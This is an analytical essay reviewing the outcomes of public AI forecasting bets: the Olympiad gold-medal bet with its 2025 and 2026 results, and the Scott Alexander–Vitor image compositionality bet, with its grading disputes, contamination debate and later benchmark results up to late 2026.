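Christiano had thought that if an AI won gold, it would most likely be a more traditional theorem prover, such as GPT-f, an early OpenAI system. He expected the win to come in a year when 28 points were enough for gold, and he thought it very unlikely that a language model could solve hard combinatorics problems that fit no standard method. Instead, two language models won gold in 2025, when the cutoff was 35. He was right about hard combinatorics, at least that year, because that was the problem both models missed.

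The approach he expected to work also succeeded. In 2025, the company Harmonic solved the same five problems with a system that writes formal proofs, according to Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025). His forecast was therefore too low for both kinds of system, and his larger mistake was expecting so little from language models.

It is less certain how general the winning models were. OpenAI's researchers said they had done very little work specific to the Olympiad and had used new general methods for tasks whose results are hard to check. Google also called its methods general, but it had trained its model on theorem-proving data, supplied a collection of good solutions, and added hints about how to approach Olympiad problems. Marcus noted that OpenAI's model had scored only slightly higher than DeepMind's specialized systems in 2024, and said people were assuming the new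 model was far more general without direct evidence. A commenter on LessWrong objected that a computer can in principle check any mathematical proof once someone has translated it into formal language, so success at proofs does not show that the same training would work where no such check exists.

The 2025 systems worked differently from AlphaProof in 2024, though these doubts were reasonable in July 2025. AlphaProof needed people to translate the problems into a formal language and wrote its proofs in that language, so it resembled the hybrids of neural networks and symbolic systems that Marcus favored. A year later, language models read the same kind of problem in plain English and wrote proofs that human graders accepted, without a separate symbolic system. This result favors the scaling proponents, though the improvement came from new training methods and longer reasoning as well as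 from size.

The result's implications for the argument about takeoff are less clear. Some of what happened fits the lesson Christiano had promised to draw, that engineering effort matters more than the steady growth of models. Brown said that a small team led by Alexander Wei had pursued a research idea few believed in, and that the result surprised even many people at OpenAI. This is also close to Yudkowsky's suspicion that theorem proving needed one key idea.

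Other facts fit Christiano's original picture of many competitors making steady progress. Google reached the same score within days, using a somewhat different method. David White, who described himself as a professional mathematician, noted that the result came roughly on schedule, judging by a graph from the organization METR of the length of tasks AI agents can complete. On that graph, agents were due to manage tasks of about an hour and a half, the average time an Olympiad contestant has for each problem. The medal showed who had forecast the Olympiad better, but people could explain it with either theory of takeoff.

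### How much could the 2025 problems show?

Three weeks after the contest, Epoch AI argued that the gold medals gave little evidence about whether AI had gained new abilities. It relied on difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, who rates an easy problem about 5 and a "brutal" one 50. An Olympiad usually has two easy, two medium and two hard problems, but the 2025 contest had only one hard problem, which was extremely hard.

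| 2025 problem | Subject | Evan Chen's rating | What the AI models did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Combinatorics and geometry | 5 | Solved it, with a lot of algebra in place of one geometric insight |
| 2 | Geometry | 20 | Solved it by long calculation |
| 3 | Number theory | 25 | Solved it by the same direct approach that people use |
| 4 | Number theory | 15 | Solved it by the same direct approach that people use |
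| 5 | Algebra | 15 | Solved it by the same direct approach that people use |
| 6 | Combinatorics | 50 | Did not find the right answer |

Chen's ratings begin in 2000, and only one other contest in them had five problems rated 25 or lower. Earlier systems had solved harder problems, including one rated 40 that AlphaProof solved in 2024. In May 2025, Google announced that Deep Think had solved a problem rated 30 from the USA Mathematical Olympiad, a national contest of similar difficulty. The 2025 problems could therefore show only that the new models' limit lay between 25 and 50.

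Epoch AI also read the five proofs and found nothing in them that required a new kind of reasoning. Problem 3 gives a rule that holds for all pairs of positive whole numbers, and trying prime numbers in it quickly leads to the solution. Problem 1 is easy for a person who sees that one of the lines must cover a side of a triangle, because removing that line leaves a smaller version of the same puzzle. The models needed paragraphs of algebra to establish this.

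Epoch AI did find that the models had become more reliable. Each could submit only one proof per problem, and all five proofs were free of logical gaps. Publicly available models had done much worse on the same problems. The best of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, fully solved only problem 3, even with four attempts, each selected from 32 candidate proofs. Marcus's main complaint about deep learning was that it is unreliable, so this improvement matters more to the wider debate than Epoch AI's title suggests. But his complaint was about cases far from the training examples, and by Epoch AI's account these five problems were fairly conventional.

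Some people had made a similar argument before Epoch AI did. One commenter on LessWrong said the result was obviously going to happen. Another, Garrett Baker, answered that expecting something eventually is different from expecting it now, from a particular company. The bet's market supports Baker, since its price was about 40% just before OpenAI's announcement. Mowshowitz, writing before Epoch AI's analysis appeared, accepted that problem 3 was unusually easy. He thought the score mattered less than the fact that general language models had achieved it without tools.

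Epoch AI's forecasts show how much depended on the choice of problems. Before the contest, it gave a 70% chance that AlphaProof would win gold and a 60% chance that at least one language model would solve three problems. It gave a 5% chance that a language model would produce a creative solution or solve problem 3 or 6. Two language models then solved problem 3. The forecast was wrong as written, mostly because problem 3 is usually one of the two hardest and this time was not. More than 15% of the students solved it, a higher share than for any problem 3 in the previous ten years. Christiano had run into the same difficulty when he tried to define the hardest problem in advance.

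Yudkowsky therefore won partly by luck. If the Olympiad had included the usual two hard problems, the models might have solved only four, which would have earned gold only if the cutoff had also been lower. Christiano had allowed for this kind of luck when he raised his estimate to 8%. Yudkowsky's win is still valid, but the luck makes it weaker evidence about how AI develops.

### Perfect scores in 2026

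A year later, AI solved the hard problems as well. Richard Chen reported in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (2026) that dots-note-3.0, a model from the Chinese social media company RedNote (also called Xiaohongshu), scored 42 out of 42 at the 2026 Olympiad in Shanghai. It was the smallest model in a family of three, and RedNote said it would release the model as open source. Huawei also announced a perfect score, according to AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100pc at top maths contest* (2026).

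The Ukrainian news site InternetUA gives more details in *Наздогнав людей* (2026). Only seven of the 666 students had perfect scores. Companies received the problems after the students had finished and had a fixed time to submit their solutions. RedNote said that the rules banned any human intervention and that it had sent its solutions to the organizers for grading. Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, unofficially tested four other systems, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI, and said that each scored 42.

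A perfect score includes the hardest problem, however it is chosen, so Christiano's doubts about that problem, which held up in 2024 and 2025, would have failed if the bet had run for one more year. Part of Epoch AI's objection was that the 2025 contest could not show how close language models were to solving a full set of Olympiad problems. The 2026 scores show that they were at most a year away.

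## Why did the 2022 bet on image generation take three years to settle?

The image bet began with a home decorating project. In 2022 Scott Alexander wanted pictures of twelve "virtues of rationality" to print on film and stick to his windows like stained glass. A friend let him use DALL-E 2, an OpenAI model that draws pictures from a written description, called a prompt. One picture was supposed to show Alexandra Elbakyan, the founder of Sci-Hub, a collection of pirated scientific papers, in a library with the site's mascot, a raven with a key in its mouth. DALL-E 2 put a window in the library instead of drawing the whole scene as stained glass, and none of the ravens it drew had a key.

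In *A Guide To Asking Robots To Design Stained Glass Windows*, Alexander blamed such mistakes on the way each part of a prompt affected the rest of the picture. When he added a moose to a portrait of the astronomer Tycho Brahe, Brahe began to look like Santa Claus. When he changed the moose to a reindeer, Brahe got a red and white cap. Alexander guessed that "a slightly better language model" would solve most of these problems and expected them to go away after a few months of research.

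In the comments on Astral Codex Ten, a reader named Vitor objected that this failure was "the very heart of the issue". Vitor thought such a request required an internal model of the world, which DALL-E 2 lacked. Language models had the same weakness, Vitor argued, and did well only when the request was vague, as with poetry. Truly solving the problem seemed "AI-complete" to Vitor, or about as hard as building a machine with general human intelligence. Vitor offered to bet on it and asked for ideas on wording the test.

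### The terms

Alexander first offered to bet $100 that an AI would draw the raven picture before 2025. Vitor agreed to bet but asked that the AI succeed on three out of five prompts, each about as complex as the raven but combining objects and properties in a different way. This was a better test, since a model might pass or fail a single prompt because of one odd association. Alexander then wrote the five prompts.

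| Style | Scene | Most unusual detail |
|---|---|---|
| Stained glass | A woman in a library, with a raven on her shoulder | The raven has a key in its mouth |
| Oil painting | A man in a factory, looking at a cat | The cat wears a top hat |
| Digital art | A child riding a llama through a desert | The llama has a bell on its tail |
| 3D render | An astronaut in space, holding a fox | The fox wears lipstick |
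| Pixel art | A farmer in a cathedral, holding a basketball | The ball is red |

On June 1, 2025, they would give these prompts to the best image model of the time, which Alexander would choose, and generate ten pictures for each prompt. Alexander would win if, on at least three prompts, at least one of the ten pictures had the scene "correct in every particular". The loser would pay $100, and Alexander would announce the result on his blog. If they disagreed, Gwern, who wrote *The Scaling Hypothesis*, would judge. If they couldn't get access to the best model, they would look at its maker's public demonstrations, and the loser would pay only if both agreed on who was right.

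Surge AI, which later graded some of the pictures, reported the stake as $3,000. This is probably a mistake, since Alexander gave it as $100 in both the original terms and his final account.

The terms were strict about each picture but lenient about the number of attempts. Suppose a model draws each of these scenes correctly one time in ten, and its attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of ten pictures is right is

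1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

The chance of doing this on three or more of the five prompts is then about 77%, so a model that failed nine times out of ten would probably have won the bet for Alexander. A model that failed 19 times out of 20 would still have had a 32% chance of winning it.

Two of the prompts were also ambiguous. A reader asked what would happen if the man wore the top hat or the astronaut wore the lipstick, which the grammar also allows. Alexander meant the cat to wear the hat and the fox to wear the lipstick, but the terms did not specify this.

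The terms also set a date for the test and not a deadline, so neither side could win early unless the other agreed.

### Alexander's claim of victory

In September 2022, three months after making the bet, Alexander announced that he had won. The public could not use Google's two new image models, Imagen and Parti, so he asked around until a Google employee got permission to run the prompts on them. In *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, Alexander judged that Imagen had drawn three of the five scenes correctly and Parti two. DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion, a model that anyone could download, got none. Parti also drew a third scene correctly, but only on its eleventh picture, one more than the terms allowed.

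Google did not let Imagen draw people, so Alexander replaced the people in the prompts with robots. He agreed that Imagen had failed on the raven and the fox, but counted the cat, the llama and the farmer as successes. The weakest of the three was the farmer, a robot with a little hat. Alexander accepted it as "sort of an attempt at a robot farmer" because the original bet had not asked for a robot, and he thought a robot farmer was harder to draw. He had been stricter with DALL-E 2, giving it no credit for a farmer who stood in front of a cathedral instead of inside it.

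Google had announced Imagen in May, so Alexander thought an AI could probably have won the bet before he and Vitor made it.

Gary Marcus responded by asking, in the title of an essay, whether Google had "snookered" Alexander. Alexander replied in *Open Thread 242* that Google had only run the prompts exactly as he asked. Google had sent him ten pictures for each prompt, and he had published four. He said the other six would not have changed much.

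Another objection came from a commenter on Astral Codex Ten, who agreed that Alexander could test several models to find the best one but thought he should then rerun the prompts on that model. This would have been fairer, because each additional model gives another chance of a lucky result.

### Robots in place of people

Several readers doubted that the robots were a fair substitute. DALL-E 2 tended to draw what was common in its training pictures. Many pictures show men in top hats, so when the scene included a man, it put the hat on him instead of the cat. Few pictures show robots in top hats, so a model might put the hat on the cat without understanding the sentence any better than DALL-E 2 did.

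Two readers tested this on other models. One ran the robot version of the cat prompt eight times on DALL-E, and the robot got the hat every time. The other used DALL-E mini, a much simpler model, and stated in a separate sentence that the cat was wearing the hat. Two of nine pictures were right with a robot in the scene, while all nine pictures with a man showed him in a hat. These samples are tiny, but they suggest that using a robot made the prompt only a little easier.

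Using a robot probably made the farmer prompt harder. Robots rarely appear as farmers, and Imagen seemed to draw the robot and ignore the word "farmer". Alexander allowed for this but not for the possibility that the robot made the cat prompt easier, so his only correction was in his own favor.

The comment that appears to be Vitor's reply disputed both the farmer and the llama. The only clear bell in the llama pictures was in the robot's hand, not on the tail. Vitor was "kind of sympathetic" to the use of robots, but pointed out that people would accept a robot holding a ball in ways a human hand could not. Vitor suggested agreeing on new prompts without people in them and was "not conceding just yet", though holding out felt like putting off the inevitable for a few months. Vitor regretted requiring only one correct picture out of ten, but was willing to keep the rule. The pictures had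 shifted Vitor's expectations "a fair amount" but had not changed the underlying view.

### Surge AI's raters

Alexander and Vitor had named Gwern as judge, but Edwin Chen of Surge AI stepped in first. Surge AI, which employs people to label data and rate AI output, began by showing its raters some of the Imagen pictures and asking them to guess the prompts.

| Picture | What raters described | What they did not mention |
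|---|---|---|
| Raven | A bird on the head of an old scientist or robot, who holds a cane or an umbrella | A bird on a shoulder, or a key |
| Cat | A blue robot beside a cat in a top hat, on a stage or against a striped background | A factory, or the robot looking at the cat |
| Llama | A blue robot riding a llama with a bell around its neck or hanging from its snout | A bell on the tail |
| Fox | An astronaut with a small fox standing on one hand | Lipstick |
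| Farmer | A robot with a basketball in or above its hand | A farmer or a cathedral |

Guessing the prompt is a harsher test than the bet required, because people leave out details even when a picture shows them clearly. Nobody mentioned a factory in the cat picture, but most raters accepted the picture once they knew the prompt. A guess is stronger evidence that a picture failed when it includes something that contradicts the prompt, such as a bell around the llama's neck.

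Ten raters then saw each picture with its prompt and judged whether the picture was accurate. The best cat picture got nine votes out of ten, and two others got seven each. Some raters who voted no could not recognize a factory, and others did not think the robot was looking at the cat.

Raters split five to five on the best llama picture. Some thought the object at the llama's rear was a globe rather than a bell, and some were unsure whether it was attached to the llama or held by the robot. In another picture, raters agreed there was a bell but said it was on the llama's rump, not its tail.

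The other three prompts failed. No picture showed a raven with a key in its mouth on the robot's shoulder. Nobody accepted a fox picture, because no lipstick was visible on the foxes, though Surge AI said Alexander's copies might be sharp enough to show some. Nobody thought any robot looked like a farmer or stood inside a cathedral, and most of the basketballs looked orange. Even if the llama prompt had counted, Imagen would have had only two successes.

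Surge AI also gave the robot prompts to DALL-E 2. Twenty raters compared its pictures with Imagen's on a five-point scale, without knowing which model had drawn which. They preferred Imagen for the raven, the llama and, narrowly, the cat, and DALL-E 2 for the fox and, slightly, the farmer. The farmer result conflicted with Alexander's scoring, which had given Imagen credit for that prompt and DALL-E 2 none. Raters disagreed about the cat because some thought the prompt put the hat on the robot.

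Surge AI concluded that the bet should continue. In *Open Thread 245*, Alexander accepted that most of the people surveyed saw one or two matches, not three. He withdrew his claim, apologized to Vitor and others, and said the bet was still on. He also recorded the error on *Mistakes*, his list of serious errors, in an entry dated October 8, 2022.

Alexander was right to retract his claim. He knew what he had asked for when he looked at the pictures, so he could easily see a robot with a hat as a farmer. The raters had no stake in the result, and they clearly agreed with him on only one of the three successes he had claimed.

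### The later rounds

People tried the prompts on several newer models over the next three years. The table gives the main results, including the two conflicting counts from 2022.

| Date | Model | Who graded the pictures | Score | Prompts passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | Alexander | 0 of 5 | None |
| September 2022 | Imagen | Alexander | 3 of 5 | Cat, llama, farmer |
| Autumn 2022 | Imagen, same pictures | Surge AI, ten raters | 1 of 5 | Cat |
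| January 2024 | Midjourney | Surge AI, five raters | 0 of 5 | None |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | Surge AI, five raters | 2 of 5 | Cat, farmer |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | The user who posted the pictures | 4 of 5 | All but the raven |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3, same pictures | Alexander | 3 of 5 | Cat, llama, farmer |
| June 1, 2025 | GPT-4o | Alexander, then Gwern | 5 of 5 | All |

Many forecasters had expected the bet to end in 2023. Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022) opened in December 2022, and the test was whether Edwin Chen was satisfied. It drew 85 forecasters and shows a community prediction of 90%. Alexander had also put the question in his blog's prediction contest for 2023, and later reported that prediction markets gave it a 62% chance.

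Edwin Chen (2024) published the results on January 8 in *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet*. His company had collected ten pictures per prompt from each of the two models, and this time both could draw people. Five raters judged each picture. All 50 of Midjourney's pictures failed. Several merged the astronaut with the fox or the man with the cat, and one turned a basketball into the sun.

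DALL-E 3, OpenAI's successor to DALL-E 2, did much better on the cat prompt, with nine correct pictures out of ten. It got two out of ten right on the farmer prompt, mostly because the basketballs looked orange. It got none right on the llama and raven prompts, where the bell and the key were never close to the right place.

DALL-E 3 nearly passed the fox prompt, which required an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick. In one picture the fox wore lipstick but was floating in front of the astronaut. In another the astronaut was holding the fox, but the red at its mouth did not look like lipstick. Surge AI asked people who write detailed prompts for a living to describe both pictures. For the first, one of them described red lipstick and a floating fox. For the second, one saw a cherry coming out of the fox's mouth and another saw its tongue. If a single picture had met both requirements,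 DALL-E 3 would have passed three prompts.

The forecasters were wrong, but by one picture. They also had to predict how strict Chen would be, and he had already rejected pictures that Alexander accepted. One result can't show that 90% was a bad forecast, but the lower figure was closer. If both figures date from about the same time, the Bayes factor is

38% ÷ 10% = 3.8

in favor of the markets, or about 1.9 bits. Some market users blamed the judge. Alexander quotes one who asked, "Are you kidding me?"

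### Two counts in late 2024

Models probably became good enough to win the bet in the second half of 2024, though nobody settled it then. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten tried the August 2024 version of FLUX.1, a model that anyone can download. The commenter reported that it failed on the raven and got the llama's bell right about once in ten pictures, but consistently drew the cat, the fox and the farmer, and three reliable successes would have been enough to win.

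Google's Imagen 3 gave similar results. In December 2024, a user posted its pictures for all five prompts and counted four successes. Imagen 3 had generated only four pictures per prompt, however, and its filters had blocked some of those. Another reader tried the prompts later and also counted every scene except the raven as a success. For the raven prompt, Imagen 3 kept putting the woman in a room with a stained-glass window behind her, the same mistake that had annoyed Alexander in 2022.

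Alexander was stricter when he reviewed the December pictures. He accepted the cat, the farmer and at last the llama's bell, but saw no lipstick on the fox. Three pictures were still enough to win. After his mistake in 2022, he wanted Chen to confirm the result but could not reach him, so he decided to let the bet run to its agreed date.

### The test on June 1, 2025

A reader ran the prompts for Alexander on June 1, 2025, using GPT-4o's image generator. OpenAI had introduced it in March, though Alexander dated the model to May. He counted all five pictures as correct on the first try. They also matched the requested styles much better than earlier ones had. Alexander now thought the judges had been right to reject the older models, which seemed to him to have got some scenes right by coincidence.

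Gwern agreed that Alexander had "clearly won the bet". He hesitated only over the basketball. He was willing to call it red because the whole picture had a yellow tint, and people allow for the color of the light when they judge an object's color. Gwern was a prominent scaling proponent, so a skeptic might have preferred a different judge, but Vitor had accepted him in 2022 and the decision was not close.

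Some readers found faults when Alexander published the result on Astral Codex Ten on July 8. One said the ball was orange, the normal color of a basketball, and that a human artist would have made it unmistakably red. Another thought the factory looked more like an old boiler room, with pipe fittings in places that made no sense. Even if Gwern had rejected both pictures, Alexander would still have had the three he needed to win.

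A commenter on Astral Codex Ten also argued that the result was nearly a draw, because earlier attempts had failed and the successful one came right at the deadline, so neither Alexander nor Vitor had much reason to change his mind. Results from late 2024 weaken this argument because they suggest that models could have won at least six months earlier, though no independent grader checked them. They also show that Alexander was too optimistic at first. He had expected the problems to disappear within months, but by his own later count it took about two and a half years, and he won because the bet allowed three years.

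Alexander ended his announcement by telling Vitor to email him about the $100. He did not say whether Vitor had responded to the 2025 pictures or paid.

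## Did winning the image bet show that scaling solves compositionality?

When Alexander announced his win on Astral Codex Ten, he disputed the common criticism that AI is a "stochastic parrot" that matches patterns without understanding anything. He argued that there is no basic difference between matching patterns and understanding. Models move from shallow patterns to deeper ones, he wrote, and people call it understanding once the patterns are as deep as those a human can match. He saw the image bet as another example of the cycle he had described in 2022, in which newer models do what critics said would take real understanding. He granted that people still have a kind of mental agency that AI mostly lacks, but he considered this a large difference in degree, not in kind.

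This went further than Alexander's claim in 2022. In a reply that Marcus added to his own essay that year, Alexander called Imagen's pictures "some evidence" that simple scaling and normal progress are enough for gains in compositionality. In 2025 he said the bet was about whether AI would "master image compositionality", though the terms required only three correct scenes.

Marcus replied the next day in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*. He agreed that Alexander had won the bet and that image models had improved, but accused Alexander of a "motte and bailey", proving a modest claim and then taking credit for a much bolder one. Marcus said he had stayed out of the bet because a generative model can memorize anything, and developers can make extra training data for any problem they know about. Success on five published prompts might therefore show only that developers had trained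 the model to handle those prompts. Even without such training, he argued, a few outputs reveal little about how a model made them, because different mechanisms can produce the same picture.

Marcus also presented new failures. He asked GPT-4o for a stage with five figures in a fixed order: a person missing an arm, a dog with five legs, a three-headed bear, a child with a donkey in its arms, and a doctor holding a bicycle without wheels. It failed four times in a row. In the first picture, the man had both arms, the bear had two heads and the bicycle had one wheel. Marcus found half a dozen clear failures in under an hour. He thought the cause lay in the nature of large language models, so he predicted that people would still find such failures easily in late 2027. He offered Alexander another bet.

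Vitor answered too, in the comments under Alexander's post, admitting being too pessimistic, "but not by a lot", and calling the five prompts a bit too easy. Vitor still considered compositionality one of the main weaknesses of current AI, but did not hold the "stochastic parrot" view that Alexander was arguing against, so even a clear win over Vitor could not refute that view.

### Were the five prompts in the training data?

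Contamination was possible, since the prompts had been public for three years. Marcus explained how it could have happened but gave no evidence that it did. Alexander doubted that he was important enough for anyone to train on his bet. He also argued that image models learn from pictures with captions, so a written discussion of foxes in lipstick would teach them little. One reader objected that GPT-4o handles text and pictures in the same model, and might have learned from comments explaining that the fox should wear the lipstick. Alexander replied that the older models had failed because they tended to draw plausible scenes, and lipstick is more plausible on a person, not because they had trouble with grammar.

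New prompts of the same difficulty are a better test. A reader suggested a deep-sea diver holding a rabbit wearing eyeshadow, which has the same structure as the astronaut prompt but shares no objects with it. Alexander posted a picture that the reader found convincing. Another reader changed two of Marcus's examples from 2022 and reported that the model drew both the stack of colored blocks and a horse riding a cowboy. A third spent an hour inventing increasingly complex prompts and said the vast majority worked.

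These trials were informal, and people chose which results to post. Still, a model that had merely memorized five scenes should have failed on the diver and the rabbit. Marcus concluded from GPT-4o's worse results on new prompts that it was not robust, but his new prompts were also much harder. The readers' prompts were new without being harder, and they mostly worked, so difficulty explains the failures better than novelty does. The trials cannot rule out that OpenAI trained on many scenes of this general kind, which a scaling proponent would consider ordinary training but Marcus would call a Band-Aid.

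Davis reports a more careful comparison in *Rerunning experiments on text to image generation with unusual object/body part specifications* (2025). He repeated 17 prompts he had given ChatGPT in November 2024. Each time, ChatGPT had three attempts, and Davis told it what was wrong after each failure. In November it had failed on 11 of the 17. In July 2025 it failed on four of those and on one new prompt. It could now draw a rabbit with four ears and a violin with no bridge. It still gave an airplane ordinary wings as well as eagle's wings, and it could not draw a bicycle without wheels that had an unbroken chain. Some of these prompts had also been public since 2022, so contamination may explain part of the gain.

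In 2022 Marcus had also objected that five prompts are too few, since a fair coin lands heads five times in a row once in 32 tries. He added that Alexander had tried several models and reported the best. These points were stronger then than they are against the final result, because GPT-4o drew all five scenes on the first try. If a model drew such scenes correctly 55% of the time, its chance of doing this would be

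0.55⁵ ≈ 5%

GPT-4o could therefore probably draw scenes like these more often than not. Five prompts can't show much more than that, and they provide no information about harder scenes.

Alexander himself tried a harder prompt. He asked for a fox wearing lipstick, with a red basketball under its arm, reading a newspaper with a headline about the bet, and a raven on the fox's shoulder with a key in its mouth. GPT-4o put the raven almost an arm's length from the fox's neck. Alexander compared this to a person who hears a long instruction once and can't remember all of it, though he admitted that the model has access to the prompt the whole time. He expected the problem to go away once AI could plan, draw part of a picture, check the prompt and continue. He didn't know whether this ability would emerge from scaling and training or whether people would have to add it by hand, which would put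 the skeptics closer to being right.

### Results from larger tests

Researchers have built benchmarks with hundreds of prompts to measure compositionality more systematically. GenEval (2023) has 553 short prompts about one or two objects, their colors and positions, and counts of up to four. T2I-CompBench++, which *Infinity and Beyond* (2025) uses to compare image models, also covers textures, shapes, relative depth and relations other than position. In *ConceptMix* (2024), each prompt combines two to eight concepts, and an image passes only if it gets all of them right. DALL-E 3 did best however many concepts were combined, but scores dropped significantly as the number rose.

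In *GenEval 2*, Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) had people grade pictures from eight image models released between 2022 and 2025. The best model got nearly everything right on the original GenEval. They then built a harder test of 800 prompts, each with three to ten parts. A part is an object, attribute, count or relation, so "three pink pigs jumping over a sheep" has five. The prompts combine these parts mostly at random, producing scenes such as a green bagel to the left of a metal flamingo.

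*GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026), published in October, presents a third test, made up of 801 prompts chosen because they are hard for current models.

| Test | Earlier models | Best image model |
|---|---|---|
| GenEval, graded by people | Stable Diffusion 2.1 (2022): 42.5%; Stable Diffusion XL (2023): 56.6% | Gemini 2.5 Flash Image (2025): 96.7% |
| GenEval 2, whole prompt correct, graded by people | Stable Diffusion 2.1: 2.5%; Stable Diffusion XL: 4.3% | Qwen-Image (2025): 35.8% |
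| GenOlympiad, every requirement met, graded by software | GPT-Image-1 (2025): 5.2% | Nano Banana Pro (2025): 23.9% |

GPT-Image-1, the OpenAI image generator that won Alexander's bet, drew all five of his scenes but met every requirement on only about one in twenty of GenOlympiad's prompts. Its success therefore depends heavily on the choice of prompts. In January 2024, Chen had already asked how well the bet measured understanding, since its prompts were not very detailed.

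Scores also depend on the grader. GenEval's automatic grader accepted 75.4% of Gemini 2.5 Flash Image's pictures, while people accepted 93.1%. In *EPIC* (2026), GPT-5.5 reviewed pictures that the grader had marked wrong and judged some of them correct, including pictures that tested colors, counting and positions. Contamination is another concern. *UniEvo-VL* (2026) trained a model on prompts in GenEval's format, then also tested it on GenEval 2, partly to reduce the effects of contamination and of tuning to one benchmark.

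GenEval 2 helps to show why long prompts fail. Qwen-Image got 85.3% of the individual parts right but only 35.8% of the whole prompts. If its errors were independent, its chance of getting all *n* parts right would be

0.853ⁿ

This is 62% for three parts and 20% for ten, and averages 38% over the whole test, close to the actual score. Most failures on whole prompts could therefore come from accumulated errors on single parts, without any separate inability to combine them. This fits Alexander's view that the remaining difference is one of degree. However, Kamath and colleagues found that the newest models scored close to zero on the longest prompts, which is lower than independent errors would produce. Longer prompts may contain more of the counts and relations that models most often get wrong, or combining many parts may add a further difficulty.

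### How image models changed

Most image models of 2022 and 2023 used diffusion. A text encoder turned the prompt into numbers. A second network then started from random noise and used those numbers to remove a little of it at each step until a picture remained. Engineers trained this network by adding noise to captioned pictures and having it recover the originals.

The encoder was often the weak point. Many of these models used CLIP, which OpenAI had trained to match pictures with their captions. The objects in a caption are usually enough to identify the right picture, so CLIP could match most captions without learning which figure wears the hat. It also processes only the first 77 tokens (words or pieces of words) of a prompt. Surge AI said that DALL-E acted like a "bag-of-words model", as if the order of the words did not matter. When the encoder's output did not specify who wore what,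 the second network produced common arrangements, such as a man in a top hat.

Marcus had good evidence of this weakness in 2022. He cited Winoground, a test in which a model must match two pictures to two captions that use the same words in a different order, such as "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants". None of the models tested did much better than chance, while people scored about 90%.

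Later designs relied more on language models. FLUX.1 still used diffusion but added T5, a language model that Google had trained on text. OpenAI built GPT-4o's image generator into the language model itself. OpenAI has published few details, but the basic method resembles the way a language model writes. The model treats a picture as a series of tokens, each representing a small part of the image, and predicts each token from the prompt and the tokens before it. A decoder then turns the tokens into pixels. The network that reads the prompt has therefore already learned from text how "a fox wearing lipstick" differs from "an astronaut wearing lipstick", and it can refer to the prompt throughout the drawing.

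Davis's comparison suggests that this change mattered a lot. He used ChatGPT with GPT-4o both times, but in November 2024 it wrote a description for a separate image model, while in July 2025 GPT-4o drew the pictures itself. OpenAI had also updated its models and training in between, so the new design may not explain all of the improvement.

### Did the gain come from scale?

There is less evidence that developers could have fixed the old designs just by making them bigger. On GenEval 2, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large got 14.3% of prompts right, hardly better than the 14.0% of Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. With more detailed versions of the same prompts, the scores were 19.0% and 15.8%. Hu and colleagues tested three sizes of SANA on GenOlympiad. The versions with 0.6, 1.6 and 4.8 billion parameters scored 1.2%, 1.4% and 1.0%. GenOlympiad is so hard for these small models that it might not show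 an improvement, and none of these comparisons tests what happens when the language model grows.

A scaling proponent can reply that nobody expected size alone to be enough, since Alexander's 2022 claim was about simple scaling together with normal progress. Connecting an image generator to a large language model is fairly ordinary engineering, and the language model learned to interpret sentences through the kind of training that scaling proponents favor. Developers did not need to add explicit rules about which object has which property.

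A skeptic can answer that if "more of the same" were enough, a new architecture would not have been needed. If every change that works counts as normal progress, the proponents' claim is hard to test. On the terms of his argument with Vitor, Alexander has the better case, because Vitor had thought that truly solving the problem might require something close to general human intelligence. But the result does not support the stronger claim that size alone solves compositionality.

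### What still fails in late 2026

Image models no longer have much trouble with the simplest reversals, such as "horse rides astronaut", which had been Marcus's standard example of what they could not understand. In April 2026, Willison (2026) posted a picture that ChatGPT Images 2.0 had made from a prompt for a horse riding an astronaut riding a pelican riding a bicycle. The model put every rider in the right place. It also added a police car and a road sign reading "WHY ARE YOU LIKE THIS", neither of which was in the prompt.

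Counting and positions are harder. *FineGRAIN* (Hayes, Goldblum and colleagues, 2025) reported that models often drew the wrong number of objects in the requested colors. On GenEval 2, Qwen-Image drew 99% of the objects but put only 60% of them in the right relative positions. Models also tended to give attributes to the wrong objects when a prompt described several objects with different attributes. In July 2025, Alexander's readers found that GPT-4o sometimes confused left and right, and that it nearly always set the hands of a clock to about 10:10, as in advertisements.

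GenOlympiad gives the most recent results. The table shows the percentage of prompts on which each system met every requirement. It includes two ways of using a language model. In one, GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the prompt before GPT-Image-2.5 drew the picture. In the other, GPT-6 Astra wrote a program that drew the picture.

| Kind of prompt | Nano Banana Pro | GPT-Image-2.5 | GPT-Image-2.5 with rewritten prompts | GPT-6 Astra, by program |
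|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text, such as twelve rhyming lines | 41.5 | 30.4 | 62.2 | 65.4 |
| Hidden calculation, such as 23 dice that add up to 131 | 38.1 | 6.5 | 55.8 | 58.4 |
| Scenes that contradict common sense | 27.8 | 23.0 | 33.0 | 38.4 |
| Symbols, such as circuits and sheet music | 25.6 | 20.5 | 30.4 | 45.5 |
| Consistency across a picture, such as a comic | 24.4 | 9.8 | 27.2 | 30.0 |
| Large numbers of objects and exact measurements | 17.1 | 13.2 | 24.3 | 40.8 |
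| Physical laws | 13.1 | 8.1 | 25.0 | 25.6 |
| Space and perspective | 11.2 | 18.4 | 12.5 | 26.7 |
| Knowledge of the world | 10.5 | 6.8 | 17.8 | 27.5 |
| All prompts | 23.9 | 14.9 | 33.0 | 40.5 |

Hu and colleagues deliberately chose difficult prompts, so these scores do not measure how often models fail on everyday requests. Many of the prompts also require arithmetic, physics or facts, so a failure is not always a failure of compositionality. But Marcus predicted that clear errors would still be easy to find at the end of 2027, and they were easy to find in October 2026.

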